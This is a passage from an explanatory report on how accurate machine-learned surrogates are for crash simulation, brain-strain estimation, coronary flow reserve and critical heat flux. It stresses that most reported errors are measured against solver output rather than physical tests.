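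The team then trained surrogates on the simulations and tested them on held-out solver runs. Their own network, CrashSolver, had the lowest RMSE for each vehicle.

| Vehicle | Test runs | RMSE against the solver | Error relative to displacement | Error relative to position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Yaris | 50 | 21.8 mm | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dodge Neon | 25 | 32.8 mm | 8.8% | 2.5% |
| Chevrolet Silverado | 15 | 61.5 mm | 17.1% | 3.1% |

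The last two columns describe the same predictions. A node's position includes where it was before the crash, so dividing the error by position makes the percentage smaller without making the prediction better. A reader who sees "1.5%" needs to know whether the error was divided by position.

Errors were largest for the Silverado, which has a more complex structure and only 56 training runs, compared with about 400 for the Yaris. The three competing networks had larger errors than CrashSolver on the Silverado, between 79 and 103 mm. For the Yaris, the errors of all four networks were within a millimetre of each other, and one of the competing networks had the lowest mean absolute error.

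### Why the two errors do not add up

The solver's 15% and the surrogate's 9% can't be added to get the total error against reality. The first section's identity allows the two parts to be added only as signed errors in the same quantity and the same crash, and these figures meet neither condition. The first is an error in force and the second an error in displacement. CrashSolver doesn't predict the force on the wall, and a 22 mm error in displacement does not translate into any particular error in that force.

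The figures also come from different crashes. The solver's error comes from comparing one baseline vehicle model with published test results, while the surrogate's error is an average over dozens of modified designs at different speeds. RMSE also doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low. Suppose a surrogate did predict the wall force and was 10% off the solver. If it was 10% too low, most of the solver's error would cancel, and the prediction would be about 3% above the measured force (1.146 × 0.90). If it was 10% too high, the prediction would be about 26% above the measured force. Which case applies can't be determined from the published numbers. The team would have to run the surrogate on the exact car and speed of the physical test and compare the same force curve.

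### Mistral Crash Dynamics

Mistral announced a much larger surrogate, Mistral Crash Dynamics, or Crashtral, on 3 December 2026. It was trained on about 40,000 solver runs of eight vehicles, and its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model*, the vehicles are public models, the solver is OpenRadioss, and every run is a full frontal impact with a rigid wall at 56.3 km/h. The whole collection of 55,049 runs covers ten vehicles and took about 12 million processor-core hours to produce. Crashtral predicts the state of the car at any requested moment in a single step, so errors do not build up over time steps as they can in the SEAT networks.

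Schock (2026), in *Mistral Crashtral*, gives Mistral's average errors on 873 pickup crashes, alongside those of the next-best surrogate.

| Quantity | Crashtral | Next-best surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Change in velocity | 0.36% | 0.45% |
| Occupant load criterion | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| Peak deceleration over 5 ms | 5.65% | 7.37% |

The occupant load criterion is a simple way to rate a crash pulse without simulating a dummy. It is the constant deceleration of a hypothetical occupant who moves forward 65 mm before the belt takes hold and then slows over the next 235 mm. A lower value means a gentler crash.

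Crashtral's error in peak deceleration is eight times its error in the load criterion. This is probably because the criterion depends on the car's movement over a long stretch of the crash, in which small errors cancel, whereas a peak depends on a few milliseconds. Acceleration is also the second derivative of displacement, so a small wobble in the predicted position causes a large error in the deceleration. A 1 mm wobble every 50 ms puts the deceleration off by up to 1.6 g, and the same wobble every 20 ms puts it off by up to 10 g.

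The load criterion is a sensible choice for comparing the overall severity of two front ends, and Crashtral seems able to tell designs apart by it. Razzaq reports an average error of 0.56 g and an R² of 0.96 on 128 held-out crashes, which together imply that the criterion's standard deviation across those crashes was about 3.5 g. (This must be a different test from the one with the 0.70% error, because 0.56 g would be 0.70% only if the criterion were about 80 g, far more than a car would produce at this speed.) Deciding when an airbag should fire, or whether a brief spike will injure someone, requires the peak, and its typical error of 5.65% could easily exceed the difference between two designs.

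The solver's error may be larger than the surrogate's. Crashtral was trained on simulations from the same solver program that Elrefaie and colleagues compared with physical tests, though possibly with different settings. In a simplified crash with constant deceleration, shortening the pulse by a fifth raises the load criterion from about 20 g to 24 g. If Crashtral's training data contain a similar error, the surrogate reproduces it to within 0.70%.

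Crashtral's accuracy also fell sharply on a vehicle outside its training data. Razzaq reports an error of 106.2 mm on one such pickup, which dropped to 16.9 mm after Mistral trained the model further on 100 simulations of that vehicle. Schock reports that Crashtral needed 44 new simulations of an unseen truck to reach a target accuracy, while the best single-vehicle surrogate needed 108. Crashtral therefore reduces the number of simulations required, but a car maker with a new body shell still has to run its solver dozens of times before the surrogate is of much use.

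Mistral and BMW formed a crash simulation partnership in May 2026, which BMW sees as a first step toward wider use of specialised AI in vehicle development (Jha, 2026, *BMW joins forces with Mistral AI on crash simulation*). BMW has more than a petabyte of crash simulation data, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* describes the goal as reasoning models that work with several kinds of engineering data, which is broader than a surrogate. Schock notes that BMW's announcement does not link the partnership to Crashtral, so Crashtral's scores are not evidence about BMW's cars, or vice versa.

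### What anyone has compared with a crashed car

The only figures above from physical crash tests are Elrefaie and colleagues' comparisons of wall force, duration and impact speed, which evaluate a solver. The surrogate errors in the SEAT study, CarCrashNet and Mistral's results are all measured against solver output. The evidence that a crash surrogate predicts survival space or peak deceleration in a real car is therefore indirect. For survival space it is also incomplete, because none of the figures above compare a solver's prediction with a physical test.

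Developers can use "validated" for what engineers would call a comparison with a solver. For example, NVIDIA's *Structural Mechanics* (2026) describes a method for training crash surrogates as "validated" on a simulated body shell of about 400,000 nodes. *BAT-NO* (2026) tests a surrogate for the pillar beside the occupant under a good range of conditions, including different impact heights and different stiffnesses of the structure that holds the pillar, but these tests are also simulations, and the test designs fall within the range of the training designs.

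Schock reports that Stellantis, the maker of Jeep, is evaluating Crashtral on the company's own crash reference data. If those data include crash test measurements, the result could be the first useful check of a surrogate of this kind, but "reference data" could equally mean the company's solver runs.

Toyota said in 2010 that it carried out more than 1,600 physical crash tests a year, at about $30,000 each, and Volvo says that it crashes at least one new car a day, as Elrefaie and colleagues note. Car makers keep most of the results to themselves, as SEAT does with its vehicle model. The obstacle to comparing a crash surrogate with real crashes is therefore more a lack of public access to usable tests than a lack of tests.

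### Designs that nobody simulates

Developers reply that engineers only use a surrogate to choose which designs to simulate and test. Neil Ashton, Mistral's vice president of computational engineering, says that engineers could use Crashtral to narrow down the designs worth pursuing, but that they will still crash real prototypes (Dotson, 2026, *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering*). Nabian and colleagues likewise recommend their surrogates for early design work and say that the surrogates don't yet match the solver's accuracy.

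The reply is convincing for most designs that the surrogate wrongly approves, because a solver run follows. But a design that the surrogate wrongly rejects is never simulated or built, so no later result shows that it was the better car.

The SEAT figures indicate roughly how often this could happen. Suppose a team wants at least 300 mm of survival space and simulates only the designs for which MeshGeoFLARE predicts that much. A design that would have 310 mm in the solver has a 28% chance of being rejected, and one with 320 mm has a 6% chance. The surrogate's conservative bias is safe when an engineer is approving a design, but here it makes the rejection of good designs more likely.

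Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate designs and simulates the ten that its surrogate ranks highest. The designs' survival space in the solver has a standard deviation of 10 mm, and the surrogate's random error is about as large. The very best design has only about an even chance of being among the ten, but the best of the ten will typically have about 30 mm more survival space than the average design, compared with 32 mm for the best of all 1,000. Without a surrogate, the best of ten designs chosen at random would have about 15 mm more than average. On these assumptions, even a fairly inaccurate surrogate doubles the gain, and wrongly rejecting better designs typically loses only about 2 mm.

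This supports the developers' case more strongly than anything they have published about accuracy, but it depends on errors being independent from design to design. A surrogate can also be wrong about a whole family of designs, for instance by smoothing over an unusual way of folding that protects the occupant well. It would then reject the entire family, and the solver runs for the top ten designs would still look normal. A larger shortlist helps with independent errors, since a list of 50 has about an 80% chance of including the best design, but it doesn't help much with errors shared by a whole family.

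The solver can't catch every mistake among the approved designs either. SEAT's solver leaves out tearing, so only a crash test would reveal a sill that splits on impact, and crash tests cover only the standard positions. SEAT varied the position of the pole over 500 mm in its simulations. If engineers relied on a surrogate to find the most dangerous position in that range, and it overstated the space there, they might never simulate or test that position. Wrongly rejecting a position would then be a safety error, not just a missed opportunity.

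The reply also weakens as the time savings grow, since much of the saving comes from running the solver less. Dotson reports an estimate by Johannes Brandstetter, another Mistral vice president, that car makers spend roughly 30% of the time between first design and production on crash simulations, and that a three-year programme could shrink to two. Because 30% of three years is less than 11 months, even eliminating crash simulation would not save a full year unless faster answers also shortened other work.

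A team can check for wrong rejections by running the solver on a random sample of the designs that the surrogate discarded. If it simulates 30 of them and none is good, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the discarded designs are good. With nearly 1,000 discarded designs, almost a hundred could still be good. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs, more than the 200 that SEAT ran for its whole study. Simulating every design within about 20 mm of the cut-off takes fewer runs and would recover most of the designs that scattered errors wrongly exclude, but it would miss a family of designs that the surrogate misjudges by 50 mm.

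## Brain strain surrogates and the limits of what can be measured

Researchers can measure how far a car's pillar moves in a crash test, but not how far brain tissue stretches inside a living person during a blow hard enough to injure them. They estimate that strain with computer models of the head, and some now use surrogates that imitate those models in a fraction of a second. The surrogates reproduce the models well, but there is much less physical evidence for the models themselves, especially for severe blows and for the outer parts of the brain.

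### From a blow to a risk of injury

To estimate the risk from a blow, engineers record how the head moved, using a mouthguard fitted with sensors, a crash-test dummy or a laboratory re-enactment of a filmed collision. They feed that motion into a finite-element head model, which treats the skull as rigid and calculates how the brain lags behind it and deforms. They then reduce the strain in thousands of elements to one number, usually the maximum principal strain that 95% of the elements stay below. A risk curve, fitted to cases with known outcomes, converts that number into a probability of injury.

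Head rotation causes most of the damage in these models. In *Use of Brain Biomechanical Models for Monitoring Impact Exposure in Contact Sports*, a review by ten specialists in head modelling, Ji, Ghajari and colleagues (2022) report that rotation shears brain tissue, whereas straight-line acceleration barely strains it because the tissue is nearly incompressible. They note an exception for the brainstem, which strains noticeably when the head accelerates up or down along the line of the neck.

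A surrogate replaces the head model. Errors in the recorded motion still reach the final estimate, and so do errors in the risk curve.

### The Worcester network

In *Convolutional neural network for efficient estimation of regional brain strains*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2019) at Worcester Polytechnic Institute describe an early surrogate of this kind, which other groups have since reused. They wanted to estimate brain strain at the side of a sports field. Their finite-element model, the Worcester Head Injury Model, took about 30 minutes to simulate a typical impact and another 30 to calculate the strain in each region. The network they trained to imitate it takes less than a tenth of a second on a cheap laptop.

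The network's input is the head's rotational velocity about three axes, sampled every millisecond for 200 milliseconds and treated as a very thin image. Its filters slide along the three traces and respond to local shapes, such as a steep rise or a reversal. It predicts one strain value, and the team trained separate networks for the whole brain, the corpus callosum (the band of nerve fibres joining the brain's two halves) and the stretch along the fibres in that band.

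Wu and colleagues had few real impacts to learn from. Mouthguards had recorded 110 in college football, boxing and mixed martial arts, and a laboratory had used dummies to re-enact 53 collisions from professional football. The team made 2,592 artificial impacts from these by swapping the axes, turning each motion in a random direction and rescaling its peak velocity to between 21.9 radians per second, the median for concussions in football, and 40. They ran the Worcester model on every one.

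They then tested the network on 314 impacts that mouthguards had recorded in high-school football, none of which it had trained on. For the whole brain, it reached an R² of 0.916 and an RMSE of 0.014. From these figures, the standard deviation of strain across impacts was about 0.05, so the typical error was a little under a third of that.

The reference strains for this test were simulated. The 314 head motions came from real players, but nobody measured brain strain during any of them. The R² of 0.916 therefore describes agreement with the Worcester model only and does not validate the surrogate against experiment.

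### Why the source of the training data mattered

Wu and colleagues also trained on impacts from one source and tested on impacts from the other. The ranges below cover the three strain measures, and the reference is again the Worcester model.

| Source of the training impacts | Test impacts | R² | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouthguard recordings | 53 laboratory re-enactments | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.015 to 0.026 |
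| Laboratory re-enactments | 110 mouthguard recordings | 0.59 to 0.72 | 0.035 to 0.07 |

The team suspects that real impacts contain more varied motion than the laboratory re-enactments, which matched only the location, direction and speed of each collision. In a real impact, a player's head may speed up, slow down and reverse. A network trained on varied motion can also handle simple motion, but one trained on simple motion struggles with anything more varied. The test impacts may also explain part of the gap, since every network did best on the re-enactments.

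Doubling the number of artificial impacts made from the re-enactments narrowed the gap but did not close it. A developer who trained a network only on re-enactments would have had little warning of this gap, because networks tested on impacts from their own source had an R² above 0.937 for whole-brain strain within the intended range of severity. The training impacts were also altered copies of the test impacts, which made those same-source tests easier.

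The same problem may affect the study's R² of 0.966 from cross-validation on all 3,069 impacts. In cross-validation, researchers test the network on each tenth of the data in turn, after training it on the rest. Wu and colleagues do not mention keeping all copies of an impact in the same tenth. If they did not, the network trained on near-copies of its test cases. The high-school result is lower but more trustworthy.

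Later networks predict strain throughout the brain and over time. Ji and colleagues report errors of 2% to 3% and an R² above 0.99 for one pair, again relative to simulation. Since then, the Worcester group has refined its model's mesh until the strains converged and added blood vessels, which stiffen the tissue. A network trained on the earlier version reproduces that version's strains until someone retrains it on new simulations.

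### Testing rugby headgear with a network

Engineers have used the Worcester group's published networks to assess protective equipment. Stitt, Kabaliuk and colleagues (2024), in *Potential of Soft-Shelled Rugby Headgear to Lower Regional Brain Strain Metrics*, dropped a dummy's head and neck onto a rubber pad 1,080 times, from heights of 15 to 60 cm. The head was bare or wearing one of five kinds of headgear. They passed the recorded rotation to a later Worcester network that predicts strain in every small block, or voxel, of the brain.

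The group's earlier studies had found that all the headgear reduced peak acceleration, but the strain predictions were less favourable. Two headgear models made of denser, open-cell foam lowered the predicted strain fairly consistently. Three conventional models did not, and in some tests they raised it. In 60 cm drops onto a flat pad, one conventional model increased the average peak strain in the brainstem by between 0.03 and 0.14.

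If that result is right, strain captures something that acceleration misses, which is the main argument for using head models. Stitt and colleagues suggest that springy foam makes the head rebound and so prolongs its rotation. But the network could also be wrong. Its developers judged it sufficiently accurate for 97.1% of impacts with peak rotational accelerations between 900 and 5,100 radians per second squared, but some of the drops reached 7,345. Headgear also changes the shape of the velocity trace, and the 2019 tests showed that such networks can do badly on unfamiliar shapes.

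Running the Worcester model itself on some of the drops would help separate these explanations. At about an hour per impact, 30 drops would take little more than a day. Stitt and colleagues don't report such a check, though they call for further work with a more robust finite-element model.

*The Impact of Drop Test Conditions on Brain Strain Location and Severity* (Stilwell, Stitt and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory, went further outside the range. It compared 26 combinations of drop height, surface angle, impact location and neck, and in 12 of them the average peak acceleration exceeded 5,100. The highest strain the network predicted, 0.63 in the brainstem, came from the most extreme combination, a sideways impact at about 12,000. The general finding that blows to the side strain the brain more than blows to the forehead is probably sound, since it agrees with earlier finite-element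 studies, but the figure of 0.63 has little support.

Stilwell and colleagues themselves warn that these networks become less accurate when the impacts differ from the training data, and they cite tests across car crashes, boxing and college football. Wu and colleagues tested their network only on contact sports. Ji and colleagues suggest adapting a trained network to car crashes with a smaller set of new simulations, so a helmet or car maker would still need the head model.

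### How well head models match cadavers

The best direct evidence on strain in severe impacts comes from cadavers. Researchers implanted clusters of small markers, about as dense as the surrounding tissue, in cadaver brains and struck the heads while high-speed X-ray cameras filmed from two angles. The changing distances between the markers give an average strain for each cluster.

*Development and Validation of a New Anisotropic Visco-Hyperelastic Human Head Finite Element Model* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) compared seven such tests with version 6 of a leading head model developed for the Global Human Body Models Consortium. It scored from 0 to 1 how well the simulated strain curves matched the measured ones, based on their size, timing and shape and on whether the simulated curve stayed within a band around the measured one. The scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and averaged 0.58.

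The error in average peak strain was 15%, about half that of another published model. The measured peaks averaged 0.076 and the simulated ones 0.067, so the model tended to underestimate strain, which is non-conservative.

Even these modest figures are a best case, because Lyu and colleagues had tuned the model on the same seven tests, using an optimiser to adjust the tissue stiffness until the curves matched as closely as possible. The comparison is therefore calibration, not validation. The seven tests also came from only three cadavers, and five of the tests were on the same one.

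The same model passed many other comparisons, including several with the pressure inside the skull. Ji and colleagues explain that the pressure comparisons are weak tests of strain predictions, because pressure in a nearly incompressible brain depends mainly on the brain's mass and shape. A model can therefore predict pressure well while getting the shearing wrong.

Some researchers use separate data for tuning and testing. Ji and colleagues describe a University of Virginia model whose developers tuned it on several sets of measurements from volunteers and cadavers, then tested it on further cadaver data.

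### No measurements near the surface

In February 2026, researchers at Toyota's central laboratory stated that, to their knowledge, no cadaver data exist for checking strain outside the deep brain in injurious impacts. Atsumi, Nakahira and Iwamoto (2026), in *Axonal tract-integrated finite element brain model for predicting mild traumatic brain injury*, had built a head model containing bundles of nerve fibres and tested it against three of the cadaver impacts. It scored 0.77 to 0.89 for strain but only 0.52 to 0.60 for the displacement of the markers. (They left out the band from their scoring, so these figures are not comparable with the 0.58.)

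The better strain scores are surprising, because strain is a gradient of displacement and is usually harder to predict than displacement itself. Atsumi and colleagues attribute them to tuning the tissue's local behaviour rather than matching the model to each cadaver's head. Averaging over a cluster probably also raises the scores, since it hides fine errors.

They argue that their model still deserves reasonable confidence elsewhere in the brain because they checked its material laws against laboratory tests on tissue, including samples from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Those tests are useful evidence about the material laws, but strain near the surface also depends on how the brain slides or sticks at the skull, which tests on small samples cannot measure. Most models fix the brain to the skull. Ji and colleagues say this does not represent the anatomy perfectly, yet it can fit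 the deep cadaver data reasonably well, so the deep data are a weak test of it.

Several models that include the brain's folds predict the highest strains at the bottom of the folds, in the outer brain. Pathologists have found signs of chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a disease linked to repeated blows to the head, in the same places. This supports the predictions indirectly, and they may well be right, but nobody has compared the size of the predicted strains with a measurement.

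Ji and colleagues report that different versions of one head model can predict significantly different strains and still have similar scores. Surrogates trained on two such versions could each match their own version almost perfectly, and it might not be possible to tell from the cadaver data which surrogate was more accurate.

### One head for everyone

Most head models represent an average man. The 2019 Worcester network takes only the head's motion as input, so it predicts the same strain for any two people whose heads move in the same way. But a larger brain strains more under the same motion, and Ji and colleagues advise caution in applying generic models to women and young people.

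Upadhyay and colleagues cite a study of 52 healthy people in which the largest brain was about 81% bigger than the smallest. Published values for the long-term stiffness of brain tissue vary even more, from 12.6 to 303.3 pascals across three studies. Differences in laboratory methods may explain some of that range, but a modeller still has to choose a value.

Upadhyay and colleagues studied this problem with a surrogate that keeps the head motion fixed and takes tissue properties as input. This makes it possible to try thousands of plausible sets of properties, where the full head model would allow only a few. The uncertainty in strain varied considerably across the brain. The study covers one slice of one man's head in a mild rotation. The team had checked the full head model behind the surrogate against strains measured in the same man, which few surrogate studies can offer, but the check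 applies only to gentle motion.

### From strain to injury

The evidence for the risk curve is also weak. Lyu and colleagues simulated four real car crashes and found an average peak strain in the brain's white matter of 0.65 for a concussion and 0.74 for severe injuries, a difference of only 13%. The strain rate, or how fast the tissue stretched, was more than three times as high in the severe cases. With so few crashes, they could not fit a risk curve for this type of injury. If strain rate matters as much as these cases suggest, a surrogate that predicts only peak strain leaves out the more informative quantity.

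Atsumi and colleagues simulated eight head impacts from football and traffic accidents. The one person with no reported injury, a football player, had a higher 95th-percentile strain (0.31) than five of the seven people with symptoms. This doesn't refute the use of strain, because one of those five probably had a neck injury and reconstructing a head's motion from video or a crash test introduces errors. A measure based on how many nerve fibres stretched beyond 10% correlated better with symptoms (rank correlation 0.78), though eight cases can't establish which measure is best.

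For the concussion and the severe crashes, Lyu and colleagues' model also gave regional peak strains of 0.44 to 0.85, about 6 to 11 times the average measured peak of 0.076. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the simulated figures are averages of the ten most strained elements in a region, while the measured ones are averages over a cluster of markers. Gentle tests alone don't explain the gap, since the three cadaver impacts that Atsumi and colleagues used had peak rotational accelerations of 5,100 to 24,200 radians per second squared, as high as in many concussions or higher. The markers were not placed where they could record the highest strains.

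### Networks trained on measured brain motion

A surrogate can avoid the head model's errors by learning from measurements, as the fluid-flow networks did. *Multimodal Neural Operators for Real-Time Biomechanical Modelling of Traumatic Brain Injury* (Agarwal, Roy Sarkar and Goswami, first posted October 2025, revised April 2026) tried this with living brains. It used magnetic resonance elastography, in which a device gently vibrates a volunteer's head at 20 to 90 cycles per second while a scanner records the tiny displacement of the tissue.

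Agarwal and colleagues used 249 scans of 52 healthy volunteers to develop four neural operators, networks that turn one whole field into another. The networks predicted the displacement at every voxel from an ordinary anatomical scan, the person's age, sex and brain volume, and the frequency and direction of the vibration. Because the motion repeats, two snapshots a quarter of a cycle apart describe it fully, and the team trained separate networks for each snapshot.

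The data were split by person, with 36 people for training, 5 for tuning and 11 for the final test. Each volunteer had about five scans, so randomly splitting the scans would have tested the networks on brains that were also in the training data. The reference data are physical measurements, so this test is a validation, but only for gentle vibration and 11 people from one site.

The highest accuracy was 90.0%, which a network called DeepONet achieved on one of the two snapshots. A different network did best on the other, with 88.3%. DeepONet's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so it must have done much worse in some cases.

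### What 90% accuracy says about strain

Agarwal and colleagues scaled all displacements so that the lowest value in the data became 0 and the highest became 1. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 0.1 of the measured value on that scale. The 90% is therefore the share of voxels whose error was at most a tenth of the full range.

That is a loose tolerance. If the tissue moves equally far in both directions, a tenth of the full range is a fifth of the largest displacement. In a scan with little motion, a network could predict no movement and still score close to 100%. The study compares the four networks with each other but not with a simple guess, such as always predicting the average displacement, so it's hard to tell how much of the 90% reflects skill.

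The score is an even less reliable guide to errors in strain. Suppose the displacements in the data run from −60 to +60 micrometres, which makes the tolerance 12 micrometres. In one brain, the tissue moves in a broad wave with an amplitude of 50 micrometres and a wavelength of 60 mm, plus a fine wave with an amplitude of 10 micrometres and a wavelength of 12 mm. Each wave has a peak strain, $2\pi A/\lambda$, of about 0.005. A network that predicts the broad wave perfectly and misses the fine one is never more than 10 micrometres off, so it scores 100%. But where the two waves' strains peak together, it predicts only half of the true strain.

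The real networks made errors of this kind. DeepONet's predictions were visibly too smooth, which Agarwal and colleagues say helped its score by avoiding the large local errors that the other networks made. The basic Fourier network's errors were largest near the brain's outer boundary and where displacement changed sharply. The team concludes that the networks underpredict the localised deformation most relevant to injury. They report no error in strain, although they could have calculated strain from the measured and predicted displacements.

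Vibration scans are also limited by the load they apply. Brain tissue becomes stiffer as it stretches, and Upadhyay and colleagues point out that the scans measure it only at small deformations. A network trained on these scans has no data on how tissue behaves in a collision, however accurate it becomes. Agarwal and colleagues accept that its use for judging injury risk remains an open question.

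### Three sites, three kinds of measurement

The scans come from the Brain Biomechanics Imaging Resources, a public collection of data on about 300 healthy people aged 14 to 80. Three institutions each gathered data on roughly 100 of them. Agarwal and colleagues used only the scans from Washington University in St. Louis, and they acknowledge that this limits how well the results generalize to other people and sites.

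The other two sites ran different experiments. The University of Delaware also vibrated volunteers' heads, at 30 to 70 cycles per second, but used finer scans meant for mapping stiffness. The National Institutes of Health briefly and harmlessly rotated volunteers' heads and tracked the tissue with tagged MRI, which marks the brain with magnetic lines and films how they bend. The Delaware scans might allow a partial outside test, since the frequencies overlap. The rotation data would be a harder test and closer to a real blow.

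The table sets out what each kind of measurement covers.

| Measurement | Where it gives strain | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Markers in cadaver brains | A few clusters deep in the brain | Up to injurious |
| Tagged MRI of volunteers | Across the brain, but with one image every 18 milliseconds | Mild rotation, about 240 to 370 radians per second squared |
| Vibration scans of volunteers | Across the brain | Far below any injury |
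| Mouthguards on athletes | Nowhere, only the skull's motion | Up to concussion |

None of these gives strain across the whole brain at a severity that injures people, so the quantity that matters most for brain injury has the fewest measurements. The concussed football players in Atsumi and colleagues' cases had peak rotational accelerations of about 6,200 to 13,000 rad/s², at least 16 times the highest value in the volunteer tests. Ji and colleagues warn that extrapolating that far from the volunteer data may be flawed, because the brain's response isn't proportional to the load.

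Surrogates can still be useful within these limits. At the conference behind Ji and colleagues' review, more than 80% of voters agreed that head models have strong potential to improve injury prediction over measures of head motion alone. A helmet maker that uses a Worcester network to compare two liners can learn which one would produce less strain in the Worcester model, provided the impacts resemble the training data. To claim that the liner protects real brains better, the maker would at least need to check that the ranking holds in several head models. Agreement between models would support the claim but not prove it, since developers have tuned or tested many of them on the same few cadavers.

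## Whether accuracy carries over to other sites and to more severe events

Researchers can't check a surrogate model of the brain against measurements from the head impacts that matter most. Cardiologists, nuclear engineers and weather forecasters can check their models more fully because they have measurements from many institutions. Forecasters also see events more severe than any in their models' training data. Learned models in these fields often do well on average at new sites, but their worst known errors come from flaws in the training data and from events outside its range.

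### Blood flow in narrowed arteries

When a coronary artery narrows, doctors need to know whether the narrowing deprives the heart muscle of blood. They can thread a thin wire with a pressure sensor past it, give a drug that maximizes blood flow, and divide the pressure beyond the narrowing by the pressure before it. This ratio, the fractional flow reserve (FFR), is close to 1 in a healthy artery. Cardiologists generally consider a stent or bypass when it is 0.80 or below. An FFR estimate that is too high is non-conservative because it can leave a dangerous narrowing untreated.

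A CT scan avoids the wire, but it tends to exaggerate how narrow an artery is, and a narrow artery doesn't always restrict the flow, according to a study abstract published by Stanford Health Care. A flow solver can estimate the FFR from the shape of the artery on the scan, but the calculation is long. To replace the solver, developers generated 12,000 artificial coronary trees, ran the solver on each and trained a network on the results. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Fractional Flow Reserve Assessment*, this approach exposed the network to a wider range of narrowings and vessel sizes. Developers who generate their own arteries can include as many severe cases as they like. Crash researchers can do the same, but weather forecasters mostly cannot.

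*Artificial Intelligence in Coronary Computed Tomography Angiography* describes the MACHINE registry, which then compared the network with pressure-wire measurements in 525 vessels of 351 patients at five centres in Europe, Asia and the United States. The table combines results from two other reviews, *Current and Future Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Coronary Artery Disease* and *Application of AI in cardiovascular multimodality imaging*. AUC is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen artery that restricts flow as worse than a randomly chosen artery that does not, so guessing gives 0.5.

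| Method | Reference data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Solver output | Correlation of 0.997 |
| Network | Pressure wire | AUC of 0.84 |
| Solver | Pressure wire | AUC of 0.84 |
| CT scan alone | Pressure wire | AUC of 0.69 |
| Network | Pressure wire | Right for 78% of vessels and 85% of patients |
| CT scan alone | Pressure wire | Right for 58% of vessels and 71% of patients |

The network reproduces the solver almost perfectly but still puts about 115 of the 525 vessels on the wrong side of the cut-off. If FFR values have a standard deviation of 0.10 (an assumption), the correlation of 0.997 between the network and the solver means that they typically differ by less than 0.01. Almost all of the error therefore comes from the solver and from the scan that supplies its input, so a better network would not help. Testing only against the solver would not reveal these misclassifications.

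The registry also shows that the network corrects about half of the mistakes doctors would make from the scan alone, at five hospitals on three continents whose patients were not in its training data.

An accuracy of 78% does not transfer directly to a sixth hospital, because it depends on how many patients have values near the 0.80 cut-off. Suppose the errors in the estimated FFR are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.07. At a hospital where half the arteries have a true value of 0.65 and half 0.92, the network classifies 97% correctly. Where half are at 0.77 and half at 0.83, the same network classifies only 67% correctly. These figures are invented, but the effect is general, and it is strongest for the borderline patients whose treatment most depends on the estimate. A pooled average can also hide poor accuracy at one site. Four centres at 82% and one at 62%, with equal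 numbers of vessels, average 78%.

Calcified arteries are a harder case because calcium looks larger on a CT scan than it is. *Application of AI in cardiovascular multimodality imaging* reports that the network is still more accurate than the scan alone in calcified lesions. This doesn't show that the network is as accurate there as in other arteries, because the scan does badly when there is a lot of calcium.

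Later tests have kept the pressure wire as the reference. Peters, Symons and colleagues compared a newer network with invasive measurements in 322 vessels from 275 patients (*Diagnostic performance of a coronary CT angiography-based deep learning model*). They chose the patients retrospectively from people who had already had both a scan and an invasive measurement. Doctors rarely send a patient for an invasive measurement after a reassuring scan, so such a study will include few of the patients whom a surrogate might wrongly clear.

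### When boiling stops cooling a fuel rod

Water that boils on a reactor fuel rod carries heat away in bubbles. Above a certain heat flow per square metre, called the critical heat flux, the steam forms an insulating layer and the metal can quickly overheat. Overestimating this limit is non-conservative because it makes the rod look safer than it is. If a rod gives off 1.0 megawatt per square metre and the true limit is 1.2, the margin is 20%, but a surrogate that predicts 1.5 would show a margin of 50%.

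These surrogates learn from experiments instead of a solver, so they inherit no solver error. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency runs an international benchmark for them. It uses 24,579 measurements that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published, all from water flowing through vertical, evenly heated tubes (*Towards Overcoming Data Scarcity in Nuclear Energy* (2025)). The inputs include pressure, flow rate, inlet water temperature, and the tube's diameter and heated length.

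Engineers usually compare a surrogate with the 2006 Groeneveld lookup table, which lists critical values for many combinations of conditions. But the commission published these measurements as the data behind that table, so the table's makers had already used the points held out to test a network. This puts the network at a disadvantage, so it would be impressive if its predictions were more accurate than the table's. That result would still not be external validation, because the network's training and test data come from the same collection.

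*On the prediction of critical heat flux* (2019) shows how much the source of the data can matter. It used cross-validation to compare two learned models with the table on 1,865 measurements.

| Shape of the heated channel | Measurements | Result | Which method had an unfair advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube | 1,439 | Table slightly better | The table, built from most of these points |
| Ring-shaped gap between two tubes | 378 | Learned models better | The learned models, trained on other points of this shape |
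| Plate heated on one side | 48 | Learned models much better | The learned models, trained on other points of this shape |

Whichever method had been built with data like the test data did better. The table's errors were concentrated in the two shapes its makers had not used, which is a weakness. But the comparison doesn't show how the learned models would do on a fourth shape that was new to both methods.

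Random test sets also tend to contain near-copies of the training points, because researchers typically keep the same tube during an experiment and change the pressure or the flow only a little between measurements. This may have happened in the Worcester network's cross-validation. The average error then measures interpolation almost entirely. If 3% of the test points lay outside the region enclosed by the training data and had errors five times as large as the rest, the average would be only 12% higher than if all the errors were the same size. Holding out whole experiments instead of single points would be a stronger check.

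A reactor core also differs from a heated tube in that its rods stand in bundles, water moves between them, and each rod is hotter in some places than in others. The benchmark's second phase deals with uneven heating along the length, for which *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data* (2025) gathers published data. *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (2026) tests learned models on square bundles of rods. Such tests are much more useful to a safety engineer than more tube data, because the engineer needs to know whether the pattern learned in a tube still holds in the reactor.

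### Record heat, cold and wind

Weather forecasting provides the best evidence on whether accuracy carries over to more severe events, because the atmosphere keeps producing events that are not in any model's training data. Conventional forecasts use a solver that steps the equations of air motion forward from the current state of the atmosphere. Most learned weather models were instead trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced by combining observations with a solver.

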